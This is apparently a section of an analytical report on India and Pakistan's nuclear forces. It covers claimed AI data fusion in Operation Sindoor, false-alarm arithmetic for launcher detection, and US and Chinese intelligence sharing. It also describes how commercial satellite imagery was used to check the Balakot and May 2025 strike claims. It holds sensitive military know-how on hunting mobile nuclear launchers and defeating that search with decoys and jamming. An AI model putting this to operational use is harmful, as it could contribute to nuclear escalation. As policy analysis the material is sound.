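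India has weapons for a similar campaign, including the Harpy and Harop, which are well suited to attacking air-defence radars. But if India attacked the air defences first, Pakistan would have a strong reason to move its launchers before the surveillance drones arrived. India could instead attack the defences and the garrisons at the same time, trying to destroy the launchers in their garages. It would then need drones only to look for launchers that had already left.

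## AI that combines intelligence, and what is claimed for it in May 2025

Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one picture. For example, it can involve working out that a satellite image, a drone's radar track and an intercepted radio message all come from the same missile launcher, which has to be done before the launcher moves. Indian officers say that AI helped them do this during Operation Sindoor, India's name for its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, and one general put the accuracy at 94 per cent.

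### How data fusion works

Suppose a launcher leaves the garrison at Pano Aqil at night with two support trucks. At 2:00 an Indian receiver picks up a short radio transmission and locates it to within about 5 km. At 2:20 a radar satellite takes an image that shows three large metal objects on a nearby road. At 2:30 an aircraft on the Indian side of the border detects a group of vehicles driving south.

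The fusion software first collects these reports and puts them into a common format, with a time, a position and a margin of error for each. Machine learning helps most here with reports in words. A language model can pull a place and a time out of an informer's message, but it may confuse two villages with the same name.

Next, the software aligns the reports in time and place. Vehicles driving at 30 km/h cover 5 km in the 10 minutes between the satellite image and the aircraft's report, so the software must estimate where the three objects would be by 2:30 before it can compare the two reports. It can make much of this estimate with road maps and simple arithmetic, and a model trained on past movements can improve it. The estimate will be wrong if the crew has pulled off the road, and it gets worse as the report gets older.

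The software then has to determine whether the reports describe the same vehicles. If the position could be wrong by 1 km in any direction, the vehicles could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 square km. On a desert road at night there might be only one group of vehicles in that circle, but near a town there could be dozens. Machine learning can compare their length, speed and radar reflections to choose the most likely match. A false match is hard to undo, because if the software matches the launcher to a fuel convoy, operators will follow the convoy and later sightings of it will seem to confirm the match.

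Machine learning matters most in the fourth step, classification. After training on labelled images, a neural network can estimate how likely each vehicle is to be a launcher, and it can check thousands of vehicles much faster than analysts could. But India probably has far more images of launchers at parades and in garrisons than of launchers under nets in a wood, so the network may do badly at recognising hidden launchers. A good decoy could fool it too. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes a similar problem in nuclear command systems, where AI that performs well in simulations may struggle in actual operations because it has little real data to learn from. An opponent could also tamper with the training data so that the AI ignores certain threats.

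The software ranks the results, perhaps by missile type, confidence in the classification and age of the sighting. A poor ranking could put a launcher that analysts identified clearly two hours ago above one that a drone is watching now.

Finally, an officer sees the results, perhaps only as symbols on a map. Khan (2026) warns in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, is especially risky in a crisis full of deception and incomplete information. The officer may not realise that a symbol is based on one blurred image, or that two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same sensor.

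### What Indian officers said about Operation Sindoor

Most of the public detail comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who headed the army's information systems directorate during the operation and briefed journalists on 6 October 2025. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni said the army had combined 23 applications to give a full picture of the battlefield and assess damage after strikes. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as saying the army used AI for "multi-sensor and multi-source data fusion". Small language models helped collate and analyse the data, and people were involved in decisions throughout.

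The Statesman describes what several of the army's systems did. The table also includes Akashteer, an air-defence system that the Indian government described in the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*.

| System | Task | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) | Identify and rank threats from their electronic signals | "Over 90 per cent" or 94 per cent accuracy |
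| Trinetra, linked to Project Sanjay | Give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield | No figure |
| Weather tools | Forecast wind and other conditions for artillery and long-range missiles | 48 or 72 hours ahead, depending on the news report |
| Akashteer | Combine radar data on aircraft, missiles and drones, and direct air-defence weapons | Every incoming projectile stopped |

The 94 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret. In The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, Sahni says that the army had 26 years of data on Pakistani radio emissions, including where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit used it. The army could combine this history with live feeds to work out where "a gun or missile unit" would be on the border. Rediff's account of the same briefing gives the lower figure and applies it to tracking Pakistan's sensors.

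Neither account explains how the army measured accuracy. Sahni could have meant that 94 per cent of the predicted positions were right, that the army found 94 per cent of the real units, or that it linked 94 per cent of signals to the correct equipment. Only the first would show how often the system predicted a unit where there was none. It is also unclear how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

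Whatever the figure means, it describes units near the border that can be detected by their radio transmissions. Pakistan's longer-range launchers would probably be deeper inside the country with their radios off. Pakistan could also make the old records misleading by swapping radios between units. Sahni was describing his own former directorate's work, without test data that outsiders could check. He sounded less certain when someone asked whether AI had located enemy infantry. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* quotes him as citing "reasonably assured models", along with satellite tracking and live feeds.

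Akashteer is better evidence that India can automate part of a battle. An officer quoted in The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025) said the system automatically assigned nearby guns to hostile drones, and that none of the drones reached its target. A highly promotional Press Information Bureau release also claims perfect interception, but it credits automation and does not mention AI. Even if the claim is true, Akashteer has an easier task than a system that looks for launchers. A drone flying towards India stands out on radar against an almost empty sky, while a parked launcher may look much like nearby trucks.

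### Air bases and mobile launchers

India clearly hit fixed targets in May 2025. The Press Information Bureau names the Nur Khan and Rahimyar Khan air bases, and Indian officials showed images of the damage at briefings. But India knew where these bases were long before it had AI to help find them. The software may have been more useful against the air defences around them. The Press Information Bureau says the Indian Air Force jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied systems, and good records of radar frequencies would help with jamming.

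None of these accounts claims that AI found a Ghauri or Shaheen-II launcher away from its garrison, or that India destroyed one. The "missile unit" in Sahni's example could have been an air-defence battery. The lack of an example does not prove that India can't find nuclear launchers. India may not have looked for them, and it would have good reasons to keep a success secret.

### Why a 94 per cent detector can be mostly wrong

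Accuracy figures are misleading because launchers are rare. Suppose Pakistan has 50 longer-range launchers among 10,000 vehicles in the areas India is searching. A detector flags 94 per cent of the launchers, but also 6 per cent of the other vehicles. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any real Indian system.

Launchers flagged: 50 × 0.94 = 47

Other vehicles flagged: 9,950 × 0.06 = 597

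Share of alarms that are right: 47 ÷ (47 + 597) = 7 per cent

The detector classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its developers could truthfully call it 94 per cent accurate. A useless detector that never flagged anything would classify 9,950 correctly.

If analysts took two minutes to check each of the 644 alarms, a team of 20 would need just over an hour. A launcher could drive more than 30 km in that time.

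A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that a fuel tanker that looks like a launcher on radar is no more likely than any other truck to look like one on camera. If its error rates are the same as the first's, the second sensor would confirm 44 of the 47 launchers but only 36 of the 597 false alarms. The table compares this with other arrangements.

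| Arrangement | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 47 | 597 | 7% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 44 | 36 | 55% |
| Three independent sensors, all must agree | 42 | 2 | 95% |
| Two independent sensors, one alarm is enough | 50 | 1,158 | 4% |
| Two sensors must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 44 | 299 | 13% |
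| Two independent sensors must agree, and Pakistan adds 50 good decoys | 44 | 80 | 36% |

With three sensors, almost every alarm is right, but India would miss eight or nine launchers, more than the about five that Clary and Narang thought would be enough to deter India. If India instead acted on an alarm from either of two sensors, it would miss almost no launchers but would have more than 1,200 places to check or attack.

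Real sensors are unlikely to be fully independent. A long tanker can resemble a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image, and one net may hide a launcher from both kinds of sensor. Decoys are an even bigger problem. The last row assumes that each decoy is as likely as a real launcher to trigger an alarm. If Pakistan had one such decoy for every launcher, at most half of India's alarms would be correct, however many similar sensors it added.

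Where India searches can matter more than the quality of its software. Suppose India gets a drone to a garrison in time to watch 20 vehicles leave, five of them launchers. The same 94 per cent detector would flag an average of 4.7 launchers and 0.9 other vehicles, so 84 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Better AI would also help. Developers would have to cut a single sensor's false-alarm rate from 6 per cent to about 0.5 per cent for half its alarms to be correct in the search of 10,000 vehicles. This may be achievable with clear images, especially as AI is improving quickly, but it would not help find launchers hidden in tunnels.

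### India's later programmes

In May 2025 India was still connecting separate tools. The Tribune reports that the army modified its electronic intelligence application during the operation. Since then, India has put much of its effort into common systems. The army is developing a Unified AI Platform for operations, intelligence, logistics and training. According to The Statesman, the platform will let the army deploy approved AI tools within 24 hours. Sahni said in October 2025 that a military language model would be fully working in six months.

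In August 2026 the Indian Air Force's chief, A. P. Singh, said the force was using predictive AI and digital twins (computer models of real equipment or situations) to forecast scenarios, according to Webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026).

An agreement announced on 27 October 2026 is more directly relevant to finding launchers. The Indian AI company Sarvam will develop applications for all three armed services under a pact with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, a joint body in the defence ministry. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that the ministry's priorities include target acquisition and data fusion, with people overseeing operational decisions. The pact is for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026).

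The services will share AI models and mapping systems, which could make it easier to match an army signals report with an air force radar track. However, the pact is an agreement to develop software and will not give India more satellites or drones.

India told the UN in October 2026 that it had a framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on principles such as reliability, safety and transparency, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. A useful way to apply the framework would be to publish a false-alarm rate alongside the 94 per cent figure.

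### Pakistan's military AI

Much less is publicly known about Pakistan's programmes. Khan reports that the air force has set up AI research centres and that its Golden Eagle exercise in February 2026 combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they attack. The exercise also included cyber and space operations and practice in a "degraded environment". The army is investing in AI for surveillance, cyber operations and drones, mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage.

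Pakistan could make data fusion harder without matching India's spending. For example, it could use AI to generate realistic false radio traffic, which would probably cost far less than the satellites and aircraft India needs to check it.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

India said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to News On AIR (2026), the news service of India's state radio. In June, NDTV reported, an Indian ambassador told a UN meeting in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". Khan finds that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines make nuclear decisions.

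India and Pakistan nevertheless both abstained on a UN resolution in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start decisions to use nuclear weapons on its own. RSIS gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. India's statement in February partly met the resolution's request for a public commitment, but it was a sentence in a speech rather than a published policy.

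The two governments differ more over autonomous weapons. Pakistan wants a binding treaty, while India prefers flexible, non-binding rules. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that military AI "without meaningful human control" should be prohibited, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on such weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to restrict them.

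None of these promises about nuclear decisions would restrict software that searches for launchers. Suppose an Indian prime minister received a list of 80 suspected launchers from such software, and 36 were ordinary trucks. A person would still decide whether to attack, so India would have kept its promise. A conventional strike on the list would not even involve a decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan's complaint about risks outside command systems is therefore reasonable. In a separate submission to the UN, Pakistan warned that combining AI with "nuclear force posture and employment policies" could lead to miscalculation.

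Khan similarly argues that AI can affect nuclear stability without being part of a nuclear command system, because it can change leaders' beliefs about whether their weapons would survive and shorten the time they have to decide. Khan proposes "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences, which would require a second confirmation before they engage more targets during an unclear alert. A similar rule for suspected launchers would reduce false alarms only if the confirmation came from an independent source.

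## Intelligence from the United States and China

India and Pakistan have few satellites compared with the United States and China, so each could learn a great deal from a friendly power. A 2020 agreement allows the United States to give India maps and images useful for aiming missiles. Indian officers have accused China of giving Pakistan live intelligence during the fighting of May 2025, but Pakistan denies this.

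### What the United States can share with India

On 27 October 2020 India and the United States signed the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA). According to Business Insider India, it is essentially an agreement between India's defence ministry and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps and analyses satellite images. An analyst quoted in GlobalData's *India, US agreement to enhance defense cooperation in geospatial intelligence domain* says the two countries can exchange items including maps and data on gravity, magnetism and the Earth's exact shape.

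Accounts differ on how much India gets from the United States. USIP, a peace research institute founded by the US Congress, described real-time access to American geospatial intelligence. Vikram Mahajan, a retired captain at a US-India policy group, told HuffPost India that BECA was a framework for exchanging "mostly unclassified data". Both could be right if the exchange consists mostly of routine maps, with occasional recent satellite images.

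If BECA is only a framework, each government still decides what to send. Washington would have no duty to photograph a Pakistani garrison for India or keep sending images during a war. A separate agreement on secure communications, which ThePrint's *The 3 foundational agreements with US* dates to 2018, also matters because the United States would want a protected channel for its most sensitive images.

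### How maps and elevation data help missiles

A cruise missile can keep track of its position by measuring its own movements, but small errors build up. If the estimate drifts by 1 km an hour, a missile flying at 800 km/h will be 500 metres off after 400 km. Satellite navigation can correct this, but Pakistan might jam the signal. The missile can instead measure the height of the ground below and compare it with a stored elevation map, a method that is much harder to jam.

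Ballistic missiles need gravity data because their accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, do not register the pull of gravity. The guidance computer has to add it from a model, and gravity varies slightly from place to place.

The crew also needs the right coordinates for the target. Suppose a missile typically lands 50 metres from its aiming point, and the map puts a bunker entrance 100 metres from its true position. If the two errors are independent, the typical miss is:

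√(50² + 100²) = 112 metres

If a better map cuts the mapping error to 10 metres, the typical miss falls to 51 metres. This helps India about as much as making the warhead ten times as powerful.

India could get some of this benefit without American help, since its Cartosat-3 satellite takes pictures sharp enough to map a garrison in detail. Better maps help only with stationary targets. To hit a launcher that had left its garrison, India would need recent American images or intercepted signals, probably within minutes.

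### Reported American help, and whether it would extend to Pakistan

The best-known report of American help concerns a clash between India and China. In December 2022, hundreds of their soldiers clashed near Tawang, on the disputed Himalayan border. The following March, US News reported that the United States had known for weeks that China was planning an operation there and had warned India. The Defense Post quotes one of its sources as saying that the Indian troops "were waiting". According to The Tribune, US News also reported that the American satellite images were more detailed and arrived faster than anything the United States had given India's military before, and that they were shared under BECA.

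John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said "No, I can't confirm that" when a reporter asked about the story, according to Udayavani's *Can't confirm that* (2023). The story is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from unnamed sources. It also describes help defending a border against America's main rival, which is very different from help attacking Pakistan's nuclear forces.

Washington would have strong reasons to refuse such a request. An Indian attempt at a disarming strike could start a nuclear war, and American officials would share the blame if their images had guided it. The United States helped end the fighting in May 2025 and has since relied on Pakistan as a mediator with Iran. In November 2026, a US congressional commission called for more intelligence sharing with India, including joint tracking of Chinese naval movements, according to Free Press Journal's *China-Pakistan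 Military Partnership Raises Two-Front War Risk For India, Warns US Panel*.

But the United States cannot fully control how India uses data it already has. Elevation maps of Tibet are useless over Punjab, but a gravity model of the whole Earth would improve the accuracy of Indian missiles against Pakistan as well as China.

There is little public evidence that Israel gives India intelligence on Pakistan's nuclear forces. Israel's known contribution is equipment, including the Heron and Harop drones. The Wire reported that General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff during the 2025 conflict, said Israeli company technicians could have been in India to support such equipment.

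### Did China give Pakistan live intelligence in May 2025?

Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the Indian army's deputy chief, made the main accusation in July 2025. He said that during talks between the two armies' heads of operations, the Pakistani side knew that "such and such important vector is primed and ready for action" and asked India to pull it back. A vector here is a weapon system that carries a warhead to its target. Singh concluded that Pakistan "was getting live inputs" from China, The Wire reported. Dawn's *Army chief dismisses 'factually incorrect' claims of external input* notes that he did not explain how India knew about these inputs.

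Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, called the claims of outside support "irresponsible and factually incorrect". The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, called them "baseless", according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif rejects Indian allegations of Chinese support in border conflict*.

China's reply was vaguer. In the Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 7, 2025* (2025), the spokesperson said she was "not familiar with the specifics" and that defence cooperation with Pakistan "does not target any third party". When a reporter pressed her, she still neither confirmed nor denied that China had shared intelligence.

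Arab News' *Pakistan says sharing battlefield intel with China on India air war* (2025) had reported a more specific claim in June. Two Western diplomats and a Pakistani security official, all anonymous, said that 44 Chinese satellites had been at Pakistan's disposal. China has at least 115 satellites for surveillance and reconnaissance and another 81 for electronic signals, so 44 would be more than a fifth of the total. When asked about Chinese satellite support, Asif replied, "I don't know and I don't think so". In the same interview he called sharing intelligence "very normal", but he was answering a question about what Pakistan gives China.

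Chauhan is the most useful Indian source against Singh's version. In August 2026 he said India had no way to establish whether China had sent targeting data over secure links, and called the idea "speculation". He accepted that Pakistan had noticed when India moved BrahMos missile units, but said it could have learned this from satellites or human sources. He had a diplomatic reason to be cautious, because China's president was due in India for a summit less than a month later. However, Eastern Eye reported that he had taken a similar line in 2025, saying Pakistan could have bought satellite images commercially.

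Chauhan also said that Pakistani briefings had placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its real position. A carrier moving at 25 knots covers that distance in four to eight hours. The Pakistani navy may therefore have been working from old satellite images, or it may have had no good source at all. Either way, the error is hard to reconcile with live Chinese tracking of India's most important ships.

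Later American reports have repeated the allegation without adding much evidence. Sameer Lalwani, a specialist on South Asian security, used Singh's phrase when he told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2026 that Pakistan was "effectively receiving 'live inputs'" from Beijing, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The commission's annual report that November attributed the claim to Indian defence officials, as Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026) notes. Shaikh, writing for a Pakistani think tank, had already claimed that the commission's 2025 report exaggerated China's direct involvement.

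"Chinese support" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Kind of help | What Pakistan could do with it | Evidence for May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Find Indian aircraft, missile units and ships | Anonymous officials and Singh allege it; Pakistan denies it; similar images are on sale |
| Navigation signals | Guide its missiles and aircraft, but not find targets | Reports since 2018 that China shares data from BeiDou, its satellite navigation system |
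| Air-defence data | Track Indian aircraft and missiles in flight | Pakistan has its own Chinese-made systems; Asif denied that Chinese personnel could access its monitoring systems |
| Technical help and advice | Keep Chinese-made equipment working | A Chinese engineer described it on state television |

The engineer, Zhang Heng, works for an institute that develops Chinese fighters. State television broadcast his interview in May 2026, and Choi and Zhang of the South China Morning Post treated it as China's first confirmation of on-site support. India's foreign ministry responded that responsible countries should consider how such support affects their reputation, according to The Wire. Chauhan was less troubled, because Indian forces also rely on foreign technicians. Zhang Heng's account shows that Chinese engineers helped Pakistan during the conflict, but not that China supplied targets.

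### Pakistan's own satellites

*Built to watch India* (The Week, 2026) reports that Pakistan launched six Earth-observation satellites in the 16 months to June 2026. Business Standard names only five since January 2025, all launched on Chinese rockets: PRSC-EO1, PRSC-S1, HS-1, PRSC-EO2 and PRSC-EO3.

The satellites are officially for civilian work such as agriculture and disaster management. HS-1 is Pakistan's first hyperspectral satellite, so it may be able to distinguish some camouflage from real vegetation. PRSC-EO3 stays within 38 degrees of the equator, so it passes over northern India and Kashmir more often than it would in a near-polar orbit. Pakistan has not said it has a spy satellite, but Business Standard reports that the Pakistani air force's Space Command uses satellite data for intelligence.

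The Week suggests that these satellites and China's together allow near real-time observation of India. For Pakistan's own satellites, this is a large exaggeration. Suppose all six carry cameras, five of them in near-polar orbits. With the figures used earlier for India's satellites, each of the five would come within reach of a given Indian base 0.26 times a day in daylight, and PRSC-EO3 about 0.65 times:

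5 × 0.26 + 0.65 = about 2 passes a day

China could add far more. If half of the 44 satellites in the diplomats' claim carried cameras and half carried radars, all in near-polar orbits, they would provide about 17 more passes. The next table gives the estimated chance that at least one satellite would pass during a six-hour period when Indian preparations were visible, assuming that passes occur at random times.

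| Satellites | Passes a day | Six hours of daylight | Six hours of darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's six | 2 | 62% | 0% |
| Pakistan's six and 44 Chinese | 19 | Over 99% | 94% |

Not every pass would produce a useful image, but the difference between the rows is large enough to explain why Indian planners worry more about China's satellites than Pakistan's.

General N. S. Raja Subramani, the current Chief of Defence Staff, stated this concern explicitly on 27 November 2026. Webindia123's *Must factor China-Pakistan space connection into calculus* (2026) quotes him as saying that whatever China has in surveillance, navigation and timing "will be available to the Pakistanis", and that India should also expect Turkey to help Pakistan. Prokerala's *Pakistan-China-Turkey space axis raises new security challenges for India* (2026) gives a weaker version, in which Pakistan "could potentially"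 use these capabilities. He was describing what India should plan for and gave no new evidence about May 2025. He used the point to argue for India's planned surveillance satellites and faster military purchasing.

### How foreign help would affect a disarming strike

American data would help India most against garrisons, air bases and tunnel entrances. It could make an attack on launchers still in their garages more effective, but it would help little against those that had already left.

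Chinese images would help Pakistan disperse its launchers before an Indian attack. They might show Indian crews preparing aircraft or driving missiles out of garrisons hours or days beforehand. They would help much less against a submarine at sea or a canisterised missile that crews could fire with little visible preparation. Photographs taken an hour apart also cannot provide warning of a missile that arrives within minutes.

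Earlier warning could make a crisis safer, because Pakistan would have less need to move its launchers at the first sign of trouble. It could also cause false alarms, since India might move its missiles only to protect them. If Singh's story is true, Pakistan responded calmly to what it learned in May 2025 by having an officer ask India to pull the weapon back. That is one encouraging case, but Pakistan might react differently if it saw India preparing nuclear missiles.

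A country that relies on a patron's satellites can lose access to them when it needs them most. India could keep using American maps after a quarrel with Washington, but new images would stop at once. China could cut off Pakistan to make it back down, which would leave Pakistan with about two satellite passes a day and none at night. Pakistani commanders might not know whether China had cut the link to pressure them or India had jammed it, and jamming could look like the start of an attack.

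Each side could also misjudge how much the other's patron is helping. Pakistan cannot see what passes through BECA, so it might assume that India has live American images of its launchers even if Washington has refused to send them. India might think that Chinese satellites had supplied information that Pakistan actually got from a spy. If India then jammed those satellites, it would bring China into the conflict over help that China had not given.

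Deccan Chronicle's *China Can Back Pak Without Entering War* (2026) reports that the US commission warned in November 2026 that China can back Pakistan without entering a war. Staying out may be harder when Chinese citizens are close to the fighting. Zhang said his team worked at a "support base" during a conflict in which India bombed Pakistani air bases. An Indian strike on such a base could kill Chinese engineers, and India might not know they were there.

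## Commercial satellite images and independent analysts

Private companies now sell satellite images sharp enough to show a missile launcher. Most of what the public knows about Pakistan's missile garrisons comes from researchers who study these images. In 2019 and 2025, outside analysts also used them to check what India and Pakistan said about their attacks on each other.

### Who sells the images and who can restrict them

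The table compares three American companies. Most of the figures come from Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (June 2026) and from Maxar (2025), now called Vantor.

| Company | Satellites | What they collect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Labs | About 200 | Photographs, mostly at about 3 m; some at 0.72 m or better | Much of the Earth every day |
| Vantor | 10 | Photographs at about 0.3 m | Up to 15 times a day in some places |
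| HawkEye 360 | 30 | Radio transmissions | Most places about every hour |

Planet's frequent but coarser images are better for noticing that something has changed at a base, and Vantor's sharper images are better for identifying what changed.

Buying an image is fairly easy. Maxar's prices started at 300,000 rupees (about $3,500) in 2025, according to ThePrint's *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked two months before*. An industry source quoted in Firstpost's *Why Maxar Technologies, US firm, is under scanner for Pahalgam satellite images* (2025) said customers could order a new image through a mobile app without setting up a company.

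The US government has the most control over this trade because it licenses the American companies. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) cites the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a US law that restricts images of Israel according to what foreign companies already sell. The government can also ask companies to withhold images. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet stopped releasing any images of the Middle East at the government's request. Vantor also limited access but said the government had not asked it to, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

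India restricts or blurs satellite images of its own military sites, but it can't make American sellers do the same, and Washington has little power over Chinese sellers. Villanueva cites reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, published images of American bases with AI labels on the military equipment, and that Iranian forces used the images to choose targets.

### How researchers study the missile garrisons

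Researchers look for buildings and vehicles that recur at several bases. *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (Kristensen, 2016) compares vehicles at the garrisons with those in pictures of the factory where Pakistan assembles its launchers. The number of axles helps distinguish the Shaheen-II launcher, which has six, from the Babur launcher, which has five. It is less useful for the shorter-range Abdali, Ghaznavi, Shaheen-I and Nasr missiles, whose launchers all have four.

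| Feature in the images | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pano Aqil and Gujranwala have similar garages, loading halls and storage bunkers | Both house missile units | The missiles are all conventional |
| Some garages at Sargodha are nearly twice as big as a short-range launcher needs | They are for Ghauri or Shaheen-II launchers | Crews use them for training |
| Akro has five-axle vehicles | It is a Babur base | None: the identification is fairly strong, but the warhead type is unknown |
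| Covered ramps at Akro and Khuzdar lead to underground structures | Crews load missiles or warheads out of sight | The structures store other equipment |

Old images are useful because a tunnel is easiest to see while workers are digging it. At Akro, Kristensen and colleagues could trace the construction of an underground facility that now lies beneath the garages. A recent image alone would show little more than the buildings at either end.

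Later images can also confirm or correct a guess. In 2016 Kristensen had not seen any launchers at Khuzdar, but he thought its long garages might be for the Shaheen-II. Later photographs showed what were probably Ghauri or Shaheen-II launchers there. He doubted that a base near Dera Ghazi Khan belonged with the others because its buildings were so different. A 2021 image showed a Shaheen-II vehicle there, without its missile compartment, and the base is now one of the six on the list. At Masroor air base, near Karachi, he first suggested that an underground facility might store nuclear weapons, but later added that it was possibly a command centre.

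Counting garages is a poor way to estimate the number of launchers. The garrison at Pano Aqil has eight garages with six spaces each and a ninth with five, or 53 spaces in all. If every space held a launcher, Pano Aqil alone would have 42 per cent of Pakistan's estimated 126 land-based launchers, but some of the spaces are probably for support vehicles.

The Federation of American Scientists, which published Kristensen's study, has repeatedly warned that images rarely show whether a base has a nuclear role. Kristensen explained in 2016 that the pictures were not sharp enough to identify every launcher with certainty, that Pakistan was probably trying to hide or disguise its launchers, and that every type could carry conventional warheads. Even at a base with a nuclear role, most launchers might be for conventional missions. He thought the warheads were at other sites, which researchers had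 not identified.

Sharper images have helped analysts identify vehicles but have not helped with the question of warheads. In 2025, Kristensen and colleagues still said their greatest challenge was the lack of reliable information to check the images against. India's intelligence agencies presumably have sources these researchers lack, such as intercepted messages and informers, but with images alone they would have the same problem.

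### The dispute over Balakot

India said its air strike near Balakot on 26 February 2019 killed "a very large number" of militants at a camp run by the group Jaish-e-Mohammad. One official put the number at about 300.

The buildings, however, were still standing. Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019) reported that a Planet image from 4 March, obtained by Reuters, showed no holes in the roofs, scorch marks or collapsed walls. The site looked almost the same as it had in April 2018. European Space Imaging's *PAKISTAN* (2019) reported no damage in an image taken the day after the strike, so Pakistan could not have fooled the analysts by repairing major damage before 4 March.

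Analysts also had to make sure they were looking at the right place, because neither military had given the target's location. Jane's, a defence publisher, matched the site's gatehouse to a photograph in the Indian media, according to The Citizen's *Jane’s Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*.

Other images showed where the bombs probably landed. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* compared Planet images from 25 and 27 February and found changes only in the woods. The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot*, co-written by Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, located three impact points using journalists' photographs of craters, infrared images of places that had lost vegetation, and the European Space Imaging picture.

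All three bombs had missed by similar distances and in nearly the same direction, which suggests a mistake in the target coordinates. The Strategist offers one possible cause. Satellite navigation measures height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps measure it from sea level. Near Balakot the two differ by about 33 metres. If the Indian Air Force mixed them up, each bomb would have flown towards a point 33 metres above its building and carried on. For a bomb descending at 30 degrees over level ground, the miss would be:

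33 ÷ tan 30° = 57 metres

At Balakot the bombs would have gone further, because the ground falls away from the ridge where the buildings stand.

India replied that its bombs had gone through the roofs and exploded inside. According to Business Today's *IAF takes on detractors, submits proof of Balakot air strike*, the air force told the government in a dossier that 80 per cent of the bombs had hit their targets. The government did not publish the dossier. An officer told the Free Press Journal that the only signs would be small entry holes. A year later, NDTV's *Forget Information War, Pakistan Knows How We Hit Them In Balakot* (2020) said its reporter had seen an image from a friendly country that showed three entry holes in one building. It said India could not release the image because of its agreement with the supplier.

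This reply is partly plausible, because the bombs were less than half a metre wide and an entry hole could be smaller than one pixel in the Planet image. Firstpost reported that Vinayak Bhat, a former Indian Army image analyst, saw four dark spots on a roof. But The Strategist argues that even a bomb with less explosive would have caused visible damage.

The four craters that villagers showed Reuters reporters in the woods are harder to explain. The air force later concluded in a review that five of the six planned bombs hit the buildings and the sixth never left its aircraft, according to an Indian Express report carried by Kashmir Despatch. NDTV reports that India fired no other weapons at the site. If both reports are right, none of India's bombs could have made the craters.

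The images cannot show whether anyone died. Agarkhedkar (2019), in *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, warns against relying on them alone and notes that Pakistan twice called off journalists' visits to the site. Reuters reporters did visit the surrounding area twice, and neither villagers nor local medical staff knew of any casualties. Together, the evidence strongly contradicts India's claim of heavy losses, though it does not rule out a small hole in a roof.

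Balakot also showed how hard it can be to assess an attack quickly. India had planned to film the strike with another type of missile, but those missiles failed to lock on to their targets, possibly because of low cloud. The next day, cloud prevented an Indian satellite from taking a useful picture. If India attacked Pakistan's launchers, it could not wait a day to learn which had survived.

### Checking the claims of May 2025

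India was better prepared to publish evidence in 2025. It released video and satellite images on the morning of its first strikes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. IntelliNews' *India releases satellite imagery confirming strikes hit key Pakistani military installations* (2025) reported that India showed more images on 11 May and said it had hit eight air bases and two radar sites. But an attacker can publish pictures of only its successes, so independent checks still mattered.

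The Washington Post reviewed more than two dozen images and videos and found damage at at least six Pakistani airfields. According to Daily Excelsior's *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure*, this included heavy damage to three hangars and two runways. NDTV reported that The New York Times also found clear damage, but much less than the two sides had claimed.

After the fighting, Pakistan's air force and military engineers advertised repair contracts at several bases, including Nur Khan, Shahbaz and Masroor. Kristensen and colleagues used these notices as another check on which bases had been damaged. Pakistan had no obvious reason to invent repairs that supported India's account. The notices are less useful for judging how serious the damage was, because a contract to resurface a runway could follow either a large crater or several small ones.

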